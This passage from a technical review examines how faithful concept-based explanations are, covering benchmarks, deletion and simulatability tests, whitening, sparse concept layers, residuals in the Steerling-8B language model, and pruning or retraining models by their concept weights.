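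In the songbird example, the weights are 2.0, 0.5 and −3.0, the concept scores are 0.4, 3.0 and 0, and the logit is 2.3. The surrogate multiplies each importance by its concept score and adds the results. This gives exactly 2.3 when the importances are the weights. When they are the contributions (0.8, 1.5 and 0), it gives 0.8 × 0.4 + 1.5 × 3.0 = 4.82, because each concept score is counted twice. The contributions themselves add up to 2.3, so they would do better with a surrogate that only added the importances.

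This complicates the benchmark that Kumar and Ahuja ran on seven methods of extracting concepts. They gave each method five concepts per class and tested it on the same 101 kinds of object:

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
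| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Even the best of the seven methods assigned about a fifth of the probability differently from the model. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful, although several had done well in tests run by their developers.

The methods differ in their importance scores as well as their concepts. CRAFT uses Sobol indices, ICE uses TCAV and ConceptSHAP uses Shapley values. None of these scores was designed to multiply concept scores, and Sobol indices can't be negative. For MCD, which represents each concept by several directions, Kumar and Ahuja set the importances to the effective weights, which are what the linear surrogate requires. They did the same for HU-MCD, a variant that finds its concepts in segments of images. Part of the gap between these two methods and the other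 three may therefore come from the form of the surrogate. Because the benchmark ranks whole methods, it doesn't show whether Sobol indices would beat weights on the same concepts.

Kumar and Ahuja give a different explanation, which is probably also true. Most of the methods find the concepts for a class using only images of that class. A concept list made from pictures of pianos may work well on pianos but gives a poor estimate of the piano logit for a picture of a crab, and the errors count every class on every image. The sparse autoencoder avoids this because it learns 505 concepts shared by all the classes. (For two of the weakest methods, implementation may matter too. Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt third-party code for ConceptSHAP and write CDISCO's importance calculation themselves.)

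The autoencoder doesn't lead on every measure or task. On face photographs with several yes-or-no attributes, MCD had a smaller logit error than the autoencoder (2.83 against 3.16) and predicted more of the attributes correctly (96.6% against 81.9%). The supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) repeats the object test on two other networks, VGG11 and InceptionV3. The autoencoder had the lowest probability error on both (0.567 and 0.226), but it matched VGG11's top class only 62.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for ICE.

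Adding concepts didn't reliably help. As the number of concepts grew, four of the methods barely improved or got worse on at least one error, and the autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. HU-MCD did better than MCD when both used few concepts and worse when they used many. HU-MCD had also done better on a deletion test in the original HU-MCD paper, so which of two closely related methods does better can depend on the test.

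### The dispute over deletion tests

Kumar and Ahuja leave deletion tests out of their comparison because they consider them too unreliable. Their first objection is that no known method is guaranteed to remove one concept completely and leave the others alone. The studies they review use many different methods. ACE, an early extraction method, paints the relevant pixels grey; MCD fills them in with plausible surroundings; CDISCO, in one of its two tests, sets some of the network's parameters to zero; and CRAFT sets the concept score to zero.

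Their second objection is that deletion creates unrealistic inputs. A non-linear network may behave unpredictably on activations unlike those in its training, so a large change in output might reflect the unrealistic input rather than the concept's importance. Earlier researchers hid a model's use of an undesirable feature from explanation methods by altering its behaviour on unrealistic inputs. Filling in realistic values would help, but it requires an accurate model of how the features vary together.

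Much of the second objection doesn't apply to concept scores in a linear layer, because the layer responds just as predictably to scores that couldn't come from a real photograph. The objection does apply if the test records a probability instead of a logit, because softmax is non-linear, or if the test deletes pixels, because the whole network then processes the altered picture.

The first objection applies fully to linear layers, because choosing zero or the dataset mean can change which concept ranks first, as in the songbird example.

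Part of the second objection also still applies when concepts are correlated. Deleting "yellow belly" but not "yellow underparts" has the same problem as shuffling only one of them, because the result depends on how training happened to divide the weight between them. The test is still a valid measure of how the model would respond to an edited score, but that may not be what the reader wants to know.

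A surrogate test has the opposite weakness with these concepts. Its inputs are realistic, but real photographs don't contain the cases that distinguish the correct explanation from some wrong ones. If the model's true weights are 2 on the belly and 0 on the underparts, an explanation with weights of (1, 1) or (10, −8) still rebuilds the logit perfectly on every real photograph, so the test can't detect the mistake. Setting one score to zero would reveal it.

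Choosing a test is harder because Kumar and Ahuja's measure applies only to the final linear layer, where deleting concept scores is also safest. In the earlier layers that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues studied, a deletion test can provide evidence about competing scores, but unrealistic activations are a much more serious concern. For example, some concepts were active on every image. The network had never processed an image without them, so its collapse when they were deleted may partly reflect how unfamiliar the altered activations were.

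Neither kind of test helps much in comparing scores on a linear layer unless one has first decided what importance should mean. Contributions are the right choice for predicting the effect of setting a concept's score to zero, which requires no experiment, and weights are the right choice for reproducing the logit on new images from a fixed list of numbers. The tests become useful when something is uncertain, such as how well extracted concepts reproduce the network's activations or how concepts interact in an earlier layer.

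### Predicting the model's output

A faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader, for example if it lists hundreds of concepts with obscure names. Simulatability tests measure whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will output, including its mistakes. Studies with people are expensive, so Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, used language models as the readers. The test has three phases:

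1. The reader gets a description of the task and, in some versions, a global explanation listing the important concepts for each class.
2. In most versions, the reader sees example texts with the model's predictions, sometimes with a local explanation of each.
3. The reader predicts the model's output on new texts. It gets no explanations in this phase, because they could give away the answer.

The result is the share of the reader's predictions that match the model's. Poché and colleagues explained classifiers that identify a person's occupation from a biography, the sentiment of a film review or the emotion in a tweet. They described each concept either by the words that activate it most strongly or by labels from another language model. They ran 24,560 combinations of settings for about $7, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the reader.

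Scores on film reviews aren't comparable with scores on biographies, so the researchers treated each setting as a vote between methods and ranked the methods by how many pairwise contests they won. Non-negative factorisation came first overall. Sparse autoencoders tied for second with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. Principal component analysis and the closely related singular value decomposition came last, ranking below a comparison in which the reader got no explanation. Non-negative factorisation also came first in a smaller set of tests with two of Google's Gemini models.

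This ranking conflicts with Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark, where the autoencoder beat both non-negative factorisation methods. The studies differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Poché and colleagues used text and extracted one set of concepts for all classes, which avoids the benchmark's problem with class-specific concepts. They also tested whether a reader could use the explanation, whereas Kumar and Ahuja used a formula in place of a reader.

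Explanations gave no detectable benefit when the reader saw the class names, apparently because GPT-4o-mini did the task itself and ignored the concepts. A clear gain appeared only when the researchers replaced names such as "Surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Even this gain is hard to interpret, because if the important concepts for Class_0 include words such as "hospital" and "operation", the reader can infer that the class means surgeons and classify the texts itself. That improves its predictions without teaching it anything about how this particular model decides. Poché and colleagues conclude that the language models don't understand the model they are predicting, and they note that people might rank the methods differently.

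Poché and colleagues found that local explanations added nothing once the reader had a global one. This is a reason for caution about long lists of contributions for individual examples. However, they showed readers a simplified version that left out concepts below a threshold and sorted the remaining importances into four levels, so small differences between scores couldn't have affected the result.

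*ConSim* also doesn't establish which importance score is best, because it uses slope times score throughout, relying on Fel and colleagues' theorem about the last layer. The same set-up could compare scores if the concepts and their descriptions stayed fixed and only the importances changed. This would test whether readers predict the model's outputs better when given contributions than when given weights, a question that deletion and surrogate tests don't answer.

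### Testing the concept scores themselves

All of these tests take the concept scores as given, so checking whether a score is based on the right part of the image requires a separate test.

Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, test this link on 40 photographs of the retina. They divide each photograph into about seven regions, black out 50 combinations of them, and record how the scores for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc change. They measure faithfulness as the correlation between how much of the relevant evidence they blacked out and how far the concept's score moved. The test includes no final layer or disease prediction, so it provides only indirect evidence about importance.

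The results varied by concept and by the system that produced the scores. With a vision-language model, the correlation for blood vessels was between 0.57 and 0.71 in all four datasets, but for lesions it ranged from 0.18 to 0.45 and was never statistically significant. With MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, lesions usually had the highest correlation, although most of MedSAM's correlations weren't significant either. Blacking out a seventh of a retina is a crude change that creates the kind of unrealistic input Kumar and Ahuja object to. Still, if a disease classifier used the vision-language model's scores and weighted "lesion" and "blood vessels" equally, there would be less reason to believe that the lesion weight reflected lesions.

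## Can a model be built so that its weights are easier to read?

Developers can remove some of the problems with concept weights by changing how they build or train the model. Most of these changes address only one problem, and some also change what a weight means.

### Normalised concept scores

The simplest change is to rescale every concept score to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before training the final linear layer. Oikarinen and colleagues did this, as did Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) in *VLG-CBM*. The trained weights are then already standardised, so the original scale of a concept's scores no longer affects its rank or whether a lasso penalty keeps it.

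The weights of rare concepts are still easy to misread. Suppose a concept scores 1 on 1% of images and 0 on the rest. After normalisation, its score is about 9.95 where it is present and −0.1 elsewhere. With a weight of 0.3, it adds about 3.0 to the logit where it is present. A concept that is present in half the images and has a weight of 0.6 ranks higher by weight, but it never moves the logit by more than 0.6.

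### Sparse final layers

A shorter list of weights is easier to read, so many developers train the final layer with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Srivastava and colleagues minimise

classification loss + λ [ (1 − α) · ½ Σw² + α Σ|w| ]

The part in square brackets, called the elastic net, mixes the ridge and lasso penalties in a proportion set by α, and λ sets its overall strength.

In principle, the ridge part prevents an arbitrary split of weight between duplicate concepts. If "yellow belly" and "yellow underparts" have identical scores and need a total weight of 2, the bracket equals 2 for the weights (2, 0) and 1 + α for the weights (1, 1), so the even split has the lower penalty whenever α is below 1. But developers who want sparse layers set α close to 1. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.99, so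 the bracket equals 2 for the first pair of weights and 1.99 for the second. If the concepts are only near-duplicates, a slight difference in how well they fit the data can outweigh this small difference in penalty.

To compare models, Srivastava and colleagues use the number of effective concepts (NEC), which is the number of nonzero weights in the final layer divided by the number of classes. They recommend an NEC of 5, so that a person can inspect every concept behind a class. They lower λ step by step until the layer has about the right number of nonzero weights, then delete the smallest ones to reach the target exactly. This last step can remove the wrong concepts. If the belly and underparts concepts each have a weight of 1, it deletes both before a beak concept with a weight of 1.5, although the pair has more influence than the beak.

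A chart of a dense model's top five concepts can leave out weights that affect many of its decisions, so it isn't a substitute for training a sparse model. On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues kept the five largest weights for each class and deleted the rest. This changed 49.21% of the decisions of Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free model. It changed only 0.12% of the decisions of Srivastava and colleagues' own model, as expected, since they had already trained it to an NEC of 5.

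### Can random concepts do as well?

Srivastava and colleagues also present a small NEC as a way to control leakage. Their argument starts from concepts that mean nothing. Suppose a network describes each image by d numbers, and each of k "concepts" is a random direction in that space. They prove that a linear layer on these k scores can imitate any linear classifier on the original d numbers, with an expected squared error of at most

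λₘₐₓ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖²

where w is the list of weights being imitated and λₘₐₓ is the largest variance of the network's features in any direction. The bound falls steadily as k grows and reaches zero at k = d. High accuracy with many concepts is therefore no evidence that the concepts mean anything.

With few concepts per class, random directions should do much worse. The table shows accuracy at an NEC of 5:

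| Network and dataset | Random concepts | Label-free model | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, birds (CUB) | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ResNet-18, birds (CUB) | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |

The third row is a problem for the argument. With ResNet-18, a model using random concepts identified 68.9% of birds with five nonzero weights per species, well ahead of the label-free model and only seven points behind VLG-CBM. This is probably because ResNet-18's features already separate the species well, so even random combinations of them are informative. A short list of weights therefore doesn't rule out leakage, and a developer should run the random comparison on the same network before crediting the accuracy to the named concepts.

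VLG-CBM is also designed to improve the concept scores. A language model lists candidate concepts for each class, and Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects described in words, draws a box around each one it finds in the training images. Srivastava and colleagues discard concepts that the detector never finds, which removes non-visual ones such as "loud music". They also train on images cropped to a single box. But they search each image only for the concepts listed for its class. If "yellow belly" isn't on a species' list, no photograph of that species gets the label, even if the bird's belly is yellow. The concept labels therefore still contain information about the class.

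### A few concepts for each input

With an NEC of 5, more than five concepts can affect a prediction, because softmax compares all the classes. A concept with zero weight for the winning class can still change that class's probability by raising or lowering another class's logit. Schrodi and colleagues therefore count a concept as active on an image if its score is nonzero and it has a nonzero weight for at least one class. By this count, VLG-CBM with an NEC of 5 uses about 3,019 concepts per ImageNet image, and the label-free model uses 4,238. The count includes concepts with very small effects, so it overstates how many matter.

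Their own model limits the number directly:

1. Extract concept vectors from a trained network by non-negative matrix factorisation.
2. Score each concept by the cosine similarity between its vector and the image's features, normalise the scores, and subtract a trained offset for each concept.
3. Keep the k highest scores and set the rest to zero.
4. Feed the result to a sparse final layer.

On ImageNet, this model used an average of 42 of its 3,000 concepts per image, and Schrodi and colleagues report that it was usually more accurate than earlier bottleneck models. Cosine similarity ignores the feature vector's length, which dominated the scores in the CUB audit. Early versions relied too heavily on a single concept, so the researchers randomly switch off some of the selected concepts during training to spread the decision over more of them.

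The selection step makes single predictions easier to explain, but it makes the weights a less reliable guide to what would happen if a score changed. In the songbird example, the weights are 2.0 for yellow belly, 0.5 for feathers and −3.0 for webbed feet. Suppose the scores after step 2 are 0.50, 0.40 and 0.39, and the model keeps the two concepts with the highest scores. It drops webbed feet, and the logit is 1.2. If the webbed-feet score rises by 0.02, webbed feet replaces feathers and the logit falls by 1.43, to −0.23. The weight alone predicts a fall of 0.06. A concept's weight also doesn't show how often the model selects it.

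### Whitening layers

Normalising gives concept scores equal variance but leaves them correlated. Chen and colleagues designed a layer called Concept Whitening that also removes the correlations. They argue that normalising isn't enough because the data can still form an elongated cloud, in which the directions towards two unrelated concepts are nearly the same.

The layer replaces batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales a network's activations, and works in two stages. It first subtracts the mean from the activations z and multiplies by a matrix M chosen so that the results, M(z − z̄), are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. Many matrices do this, because rotating whitened data leaves it whitened. The second stage uses this freedom. It takes example images of each concept and looks for perpendicular axes q₁, q₂, … that maximise

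Σⱼ (average of qⱼ · M(z − z̄) over the example images of concept j)

Each axis then gives the score for one concept. Chen and colleagues report that an existing network needs at most one more pass through the training data after the replacement, and that it remains about as accurate as the original.

Perpendicular axes can't represent two concepts that always occur together. Suppose someone uses the same stop-sign photographs as examples of "octagon" and of the word "stop". The best axis for either concept would point at the average of these images, but two perpendicular axes can't both do that. The best compromise places them 45 degrees from the average, on opposite sides, so each captures only 71% of it. The weights are no longer ambiguous, but the examples don't determine the direction along which the two scores differ, so the difference between the scores has nothing to do with octagons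 or words.

### Does whitening remove suppressors?

Suppressor concepts get their weights because their scores are correlated with those of other concepts, so decorrelating the scores might be expected to remove them. In February 2026, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tested this with five transformations. Their theoretical analysis uses the two-feature case described earlier, in which the best model computes redness − 0.8 × lighting. The table applies their transformations to that example and gives the weight on lighting when the weight on redness is 1:

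| Transformation | Weight on lighting |
|---|---|
| Standardising only | −0.57 |
| Sphering (whitens while keeping each feature close to the original) | −0.37 |
| Optimal signal preservation (the same, starting from correlations) | −0.31 |
| Cholesky whitening, redness first | −0.69 |
| Partial regression (replaces each feature by what the other can't predict) | 0 |

In their implementation, the fifth transformation, symmetric orthogonalisation, is almost identical to optimal signal preservation. Cholesky whitening leaves the first feature unchanged and removes the first feature's influence from the second, so the order of the features matters. If lighting came first, its weight would be 0.

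After sphering, the nonzero weight is correct for the score it multiplies, because the new "lighting" score is 1.18 × lighting − 0.30 × redness, which does differ between the species. The name "lighting" is now misleading, because the score also depends on redness. The Haufe pattern can't reveal this problem either, because the scores in a whitened layer are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, which makes the pattern identical to the weights.

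Partial regression seems to still work with more than two features if the model is linear and has the best possible weights. Clark and colleagues say it will not, since each residual then depends on all the others. But the weight on each residual equals the feature's entry in the Haufe pattern times a positive number, and that entry is zero for a suppressor however many features there are. In the earlier example with three colour concepts, lighting again gets zero. The result fails if a penalty moves the weights away from their best values, as happens in most sparse layers.

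The main experiment used 8 × 8 pixel images of Tetris-like shapes, similar to those in the PatternLocal tests, with smoothed background noise to create suppressors. It applied 16 attribution methods to three types of model trained on four tasks. Sphering, symmetric orthogonalisation and optimal signal preservation restored average explanation quality to nearly its level on unsmoothed backgrounds. Cholesky whitening and partial regression helped less, and the gains varied between attribution methods.

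These images are unusually well suited to whitening because smoothing mixes 64 independent noise values into 64 pixels, which a linear transformation can largely undo. Clark and colleagues note that when a dataset has more underlying causes than features, whitening has to mix informative and uninformative parts into the new features, which could make explanations worse. A bottleneck model with a few dozen concepts for real-world photographs probably has fewer features than underlying causes. Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection against suppressors.

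### Sign constraints

Another option is to forbid negative weights. In a model with one output, such as a severity grade, this rules out the duplicate weights (10, −8), but it still allows both (2, 0) and (1, 1). It also rules out some corrections that improve accuracy. In the redness example, the best nonnegative weight on lighting is zero, so accuracy falls from 95% to the 84% that redness achieves alone. Whether a correction is allowed also depends on how the concept is worded. If the list contained "cool light" instead of "warm light", the same correction would have a positive weight.

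Requiring weights to be nonnegative may have no effect in a softmax model. Suppose the weights on redness and lighting are 1 and −0.8 for the red species and both zero for the brown one. Adding 0.8 to both lighting weights leaves every probability unchanged and makes all four weights nonnegative. Lighting now counts as evidence for the brown species instead of against the red one. Weights of 10 on the belly and −8 on the underparts can be rewritten in the same way, with the belly supporting one species by 10 and the underparts supporting its rival by 8. To rule out cancellation in a softmax model, a developer would have to constrain the differences between the classes' weights.

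### Smaller concept sets

Sparse layers start with thousands of concepts and switch most of them off for each class. AnyBottle, which Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, introduced in October 2026, starts with none and adds them one at a time. It needs a trained network, a sparse autoencoder that supplies candidate concepts, and a "teacher", an ordinary classifier whose outputs the small model tries to match. Each round goes as follows:

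1. Fit the teacher's outputs as well as possible with the concepts chosen so far, and compute what is left over.
2. Take the inputs with the largest leftovers and find the regions that matter to the teacher but not to the current model.
3. Among the concepts active in those regions, add the one most closely aligned with the leftover, and retrain the final layer.

Before training the final layer, Stammer and colleagues divide each concept's scores by a chosen percentile of those scores and cap the result. This corrects for differences in scale between concepts and keeps an absent concept's score at zero.

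On five of six image datasets, AnyBottle needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier on all the active autoencoder concepts, and its accuracy was usually close to the teacher's. On the sixth, a set of skin-lesion photographs, it needed about half of the active concepts. Averaged over all six datasets, the full selection procedure used 145 concepts and was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than the teacher. With randomly chosen concepts, the model used 231 and was 2.1 points less accurate than the teacher.

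The procedure handles duplicates well. Once "yellow belly" is in the model, the leftover is uncorrelated with it, so an exact duplicate scores zero in step 3 and is never added. Which of the two is added first is still arbitrary. The procedure also adds suppressors. If the teacher computes redness − 0.8 × lighting, lighting is uncorrelated with the teacher's output, so redness is added first. Lighting is then added because it is correlated with the leftover.

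After concept selection, Stammer and colleagues retrain the final layer with nested dropout. At each training step, they pick a random cut-off and set every concept added after it to zero, which trains the layer to predict from any number of concepts at the start of the list. At prediction time, the model can stop once its confidence is high enough. It needed two concepts to reach 90% confidence on a photograph of a gorilla, but 14 to reach 95% on one of a polar bear. This training also makes the weights depend on the order of selection. If two near-duplicate concepts share a total weight of 2, only the first is available whenever the second is cut off, so training favours weights of (2, 0) over (1, 1).

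A person can check the name of each concept when there are a few dozen, but this is impractical with thousands. Stammer and colleagues recommend this check because AnyBottle selects concepts by how well they match the teacher, not by whether they are correct. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, the small model will reproduce it.

### Language models with a residual

The largest model of this kind so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they trained it on text labelled with over 33,000 concepts. Just before the output layer, the model splits its internal state h into three parts:

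h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known part is a sum of learned vectors, one per labelled concept, each multiplied by a score between 0 and 1. The unknown part has the same form, but training discovers its concepts without labels, and there are three times as many. The residual is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so the logit for each possible next token (a word or part of one) divides exactly into the same three parts:

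logit = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W) + ε · W

Here kᵢ and uⱼ are the concept scores, Kᵢ and Uⱼ are the concepts' vectors, ε is the residual, and W is the vector of output weights for that token. The concept weight is therefore Kᵢ · W, and the contribution is kᵢ(Kᵢ · W).

The parts would add up exactly even if every concept vector were random, because the residual is defined as h minus the other two parts. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the concepts explain anything. Madsen and colleagues call the extreme case residual domination, in which the residual accounts for most of the prediction and the list of contributions is correct but nearly uninformative. They discourage it by randomly dropping parts of the residual during training and by training the unknown concepts to reproduce what the known ones miss. A reader still needs to know the size of the residual to judge how much of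 a prediction the listed concepts account for.

Their measure of this is the absolute size of the known and unknown parts of the logit divided by the absolute size of all three, averaged over many predictions. It was 0.876 for Steerling-8B. This sounds reassuring, but there are two reasons to ask for more detail:

- **Unknown concepts count as explained.** If the known part is 1, the unknown part 6 and the residual 1, the measure is 0.875, although concepts with labels supply only an eighth of the total.
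- **Absolute sizes hide cancellation.** If the parts are 5, −4 and 1, the logit is 2 and the residual supplies half of it, but the measure is 0.9.

A report on a single prediction should therefore give all three terms with their signs. Comparing two candidate tokens is even better, because a residual that adds the same amount to every logit does not change any probabilities.

Removing the residual would raise the measure to 1 by construction. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller model, but it lost too much capability, so they kept the residual. The image networks in *FaCT* work without one. The division between known and unknown concepts also isn't fully settled. The statistical dependence Madsen and colleagues measured between the two parts rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, and the more the parts overlap, the more arbitrary it is which one gets the credit.

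A small residual doesn't rule out leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" whose score also encodes gender. The concept's contribution to the logit would be exact and count as explained, but the label would describe only part of what the model used.

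## What happens when people edit a model by its weights?

Someone who finds a large weight on an unwanted concept may set that weight to zero. This edit, called pruning, tests whether the weights show what the model relies on. If they do, pruning the unwanted concept should make the model more accurate wherever that concept is misleading.

### Early evidence from post-hoc models

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested pruning on their post-hoc bottleneck models, which add a concept layer to an already trained network. They used MetaShift, a collection of photographs grouped by what else is in the picture, to set up ten tasks with five classes each. In each task, the training photographs of one class also contained a misleading object. For example, every training photograph of a table included a dog, but the test photographs showed tables with cats. The researchers knew which object was misleading,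 so they pruned it by setting the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. In a second version, they also scaled up the remaining weights for "table" to restore the original total. For comparison, they fine-tuned the model on images like those in the test.

| Edit | Accuracy, post-hoc model | Accuracy, hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Pruning | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Pruning and rescaling | 75.0% | 71.3% |
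| Fine-tuning | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Without any new images, pruning and rescaling achieved nearly half the gain from fine-tuning. The hybrid improved less, probably because its second predictor works directly on the embeddings and can still detect the dog.

Pruning alone had little effect on accuracy, raising it in five of the ten tasks, lowering it in three and leaving it unchanged in two. Setting a weight w to zero lowers the logit by wc, where c is the concept's score on that image. If a photograph of a table has no dog in it and its "dog" score is zero, pruning "dog" changes nothing. Scores in a post-hoc model can also be negative, and pruning a positive weight then raises the "table" logit, as intended. But if a cat in the photograph gives "dog" a slightly positive score, pruning that weight makes the model less likely to recognise the table.

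Most of the improvement came from rescaling, which could help even if someone had pruned the wrong concept, because larger weights for "table" can make the model choose "table" more often. The reported accuracies correspond to counts out of 50 images or fewer, so they seem to cover only the affected class. If so, readers can't tell from them whether the model had started to mistake beds for tables.

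### Letting people choose the concepts

A user study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues provides better evidence. Thirty volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, edited models for nine tasks of the same kind. For each task, they saw the five classes and the ten concepts with the most positive weights for the affected class, and removed any they thought would hurt the model in the real world. Nobody told them what the misleading companion was, and they didn't see any accuracies until they finished. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts per task in 34 seconds.

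The researchers compared these choices with random pruning and greedy pruning, which removed the same number of concepts from the same ten. Greedy pruning repeatedly removes the concept whose removal improves accuracy most, so it needs test images that the volunteers didn't have. The last column below averages the paper's results for the separate tasks.

| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class | Accuracy on all five classes |
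|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 80.3% |
| Random pruning | 60.4% | 79.9% |
| Pruning by volunteers | 71.9% | 82.2% |
| Greedy pruning | 74.0% | 82.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 82.4% | 79.9% |

The volunteers raised overall accuracy by 1.9 points, which is about what a ten-point gain in one of five equally common classes would produce. Accuracy on the other four classes therefore hardly fell. Fine-tuning helped the affected class more but lowered accuracy on the others by an average of five to six points each.

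All 30 volunteers improved average accuracy on the affected class, but only eight improved it in every task. Random choices from the same ten concepts made the models worse, so the volunteers' judgement mattered. The weights gave them a useful shortlist, but the study didn't test whether a shortlist based on contributions would have been better.

### A failed replication

Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues repeated this work in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) and confirmed the original paper's main claims except the one about editing. On MetaShift, accuracy was 86.37% before pruning, 86.39% after pruning and 86.38% after pruning and rescaling. In their own user study, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 73.3% when users did the pruning, to 74.1% with random pruning and to 74.7% with greedy pruning.

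Poor choices by the users can't fully explain the result, because greedy pruning did almost as badly. The models in the MetaShift test started out far more accurate than those in the original study, which left less to fix. Midavaine and colleagues had to fill in missing details and code, so the two studies may have differed in other ways. At the least, the gains from pruning depend on details of the setup.

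### Why pruning can fail

Pruning one concept may leave another that carries the same signal. Suppose a model has the concepts "dog" and "paw", which both score 1 on photographs with a dog and 0 on the rest, and each has a weight of 1 for "table":

| | Weight on "dog" | Weight on "paw" | Amount a dog adds to the "table" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After pruning "dog" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
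| After retraining without "dog" | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Pruning removes half of the dog's effect. Retraining on the same photographs restores it, because a total weight of 2 still fits them best. The model would make the same predictions before the edit if its weights were (2, 0) or (10, −8), but pruning would have different results. With (2, 0), pruning would seem to work perfectly until someone retrained the model. With (10, −8), pruning "dog" would leave −8, so a dog would count as strong evidence against a table.

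This problem also arises without full retraining. *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates the retrained parameters with influence functions, which approximate how a change to the training problem would alter a model. If the estimate is accurate, it will also move the weight to "paw".

Pruning a concept for only one class can also leave part of its effect in a softmax model. Suppose "dog" has a weight of 1 for "table" and −0.5 for every other class. Setting the first weight to zero reduces the gap from 1.5 to 0.5, so the presence of a dog still makes "table" more likely. A model equivalent to the original could have weights of 0 and −1.5, leaving nothing to prune for "table". Setting the concept's weights to zero for every class removes its effect completely.

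Some concepts that look unwanted are useful. A person who wants a bird model to ignore lighting would naturally prune the suppressor concept "lighting", but pruning it would make the model less accurate.

### Removal and retraining

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, try to stop the signal from returning by changing the training data as well as the model. Their method, CBDebug, uses the concepts that a person removes as follows:

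1. Record the scores of the removed concepts on every training image.
2. Make a second copy of these scores and the class labels, and shuffle the labels so that they no longer have any relation to the scores.
3. Train a classifier to estimate η, the probability that a given combination of label and scores comes from the shuffled copy. Give each training image the weight η / (1 − η).
4. Blend pictures of the removed concepts into some of the images with low weights, keep their class labels, and retrain the model on the weighted images.

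These sample weights determine how much each image counts in training and are separate from the concept weights. An image gets a high sample weight if its combination of class and background is rare in the real data but more common after shuffling. Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, gives these averages for one user's choices:

| Group | Training images | Average sample weight |
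|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.6 |

Before weighting, land is the background for 5% of waterbirds and 95% of landbirds. After weighting, the shares are about 39% and 88%, so the correlation is much weaker but still present. If the method used the exact backgrounds, the average weight for waterbirds on land would be 14.7, but scores for concepts such as "beach" indicate the background imperfectly.

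The method also needs some counterexamples. If every training photograph of a table contains a dog, as in the earlier experiment, reweighting the photographs cannot give the model an example of a table without a dog.

### Does retraining work better than pruning?

Enouen and Galhotra asked six computer science graduate students to mark misleading concepts in post-hoc bottleneck models with concepts described in words and in PIP-Net models, whose concepts are recurring image patches. The students edited models trained on Waterbirds and on a version of MetaShift in which the task is to tell cats from dogs and the misleading signal is whether the scene is indoors.

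The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and background where the model is least accurate. ProtoPDebug is an older method that penalises a model for responding to image patches that users have marked.

| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
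| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| Sample weights without blending | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly but seriously harmed the post-hoc models. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the post-hoc models had too few other concepts to rely on, about 10 to 30 compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net. A shift in the balance between classes may also contribute. On average, removing a concept lowers a logit by the concept's weight times its mean score. Unless someone adjusts the constant b to compensate, the model can start to favour one class.

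The substitution problem occurs in practice with ordinary retraining. The original post-hoc model had "forest" and "tree" among its top five concepts for landbirds. After these were removed and the model was retrained in the ordinary way, "bamboo" entered the top five. In the MetaShift model, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" as a top concept for cats. After CBDebug, the top five concepts for landbirds were all features of birds.

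CBDebug improved results for the worst group in all four cases, but the post-hoc results on Waterbirds varied between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. The students also disagreed about what to remove. When two of them reviewed the same model, they agreed on concepts described in words only 51% of the time on Waterbirds and 45% on MetaShift. For PIP-Net's patches, they agreed 98% and 82% of the time, respectively.

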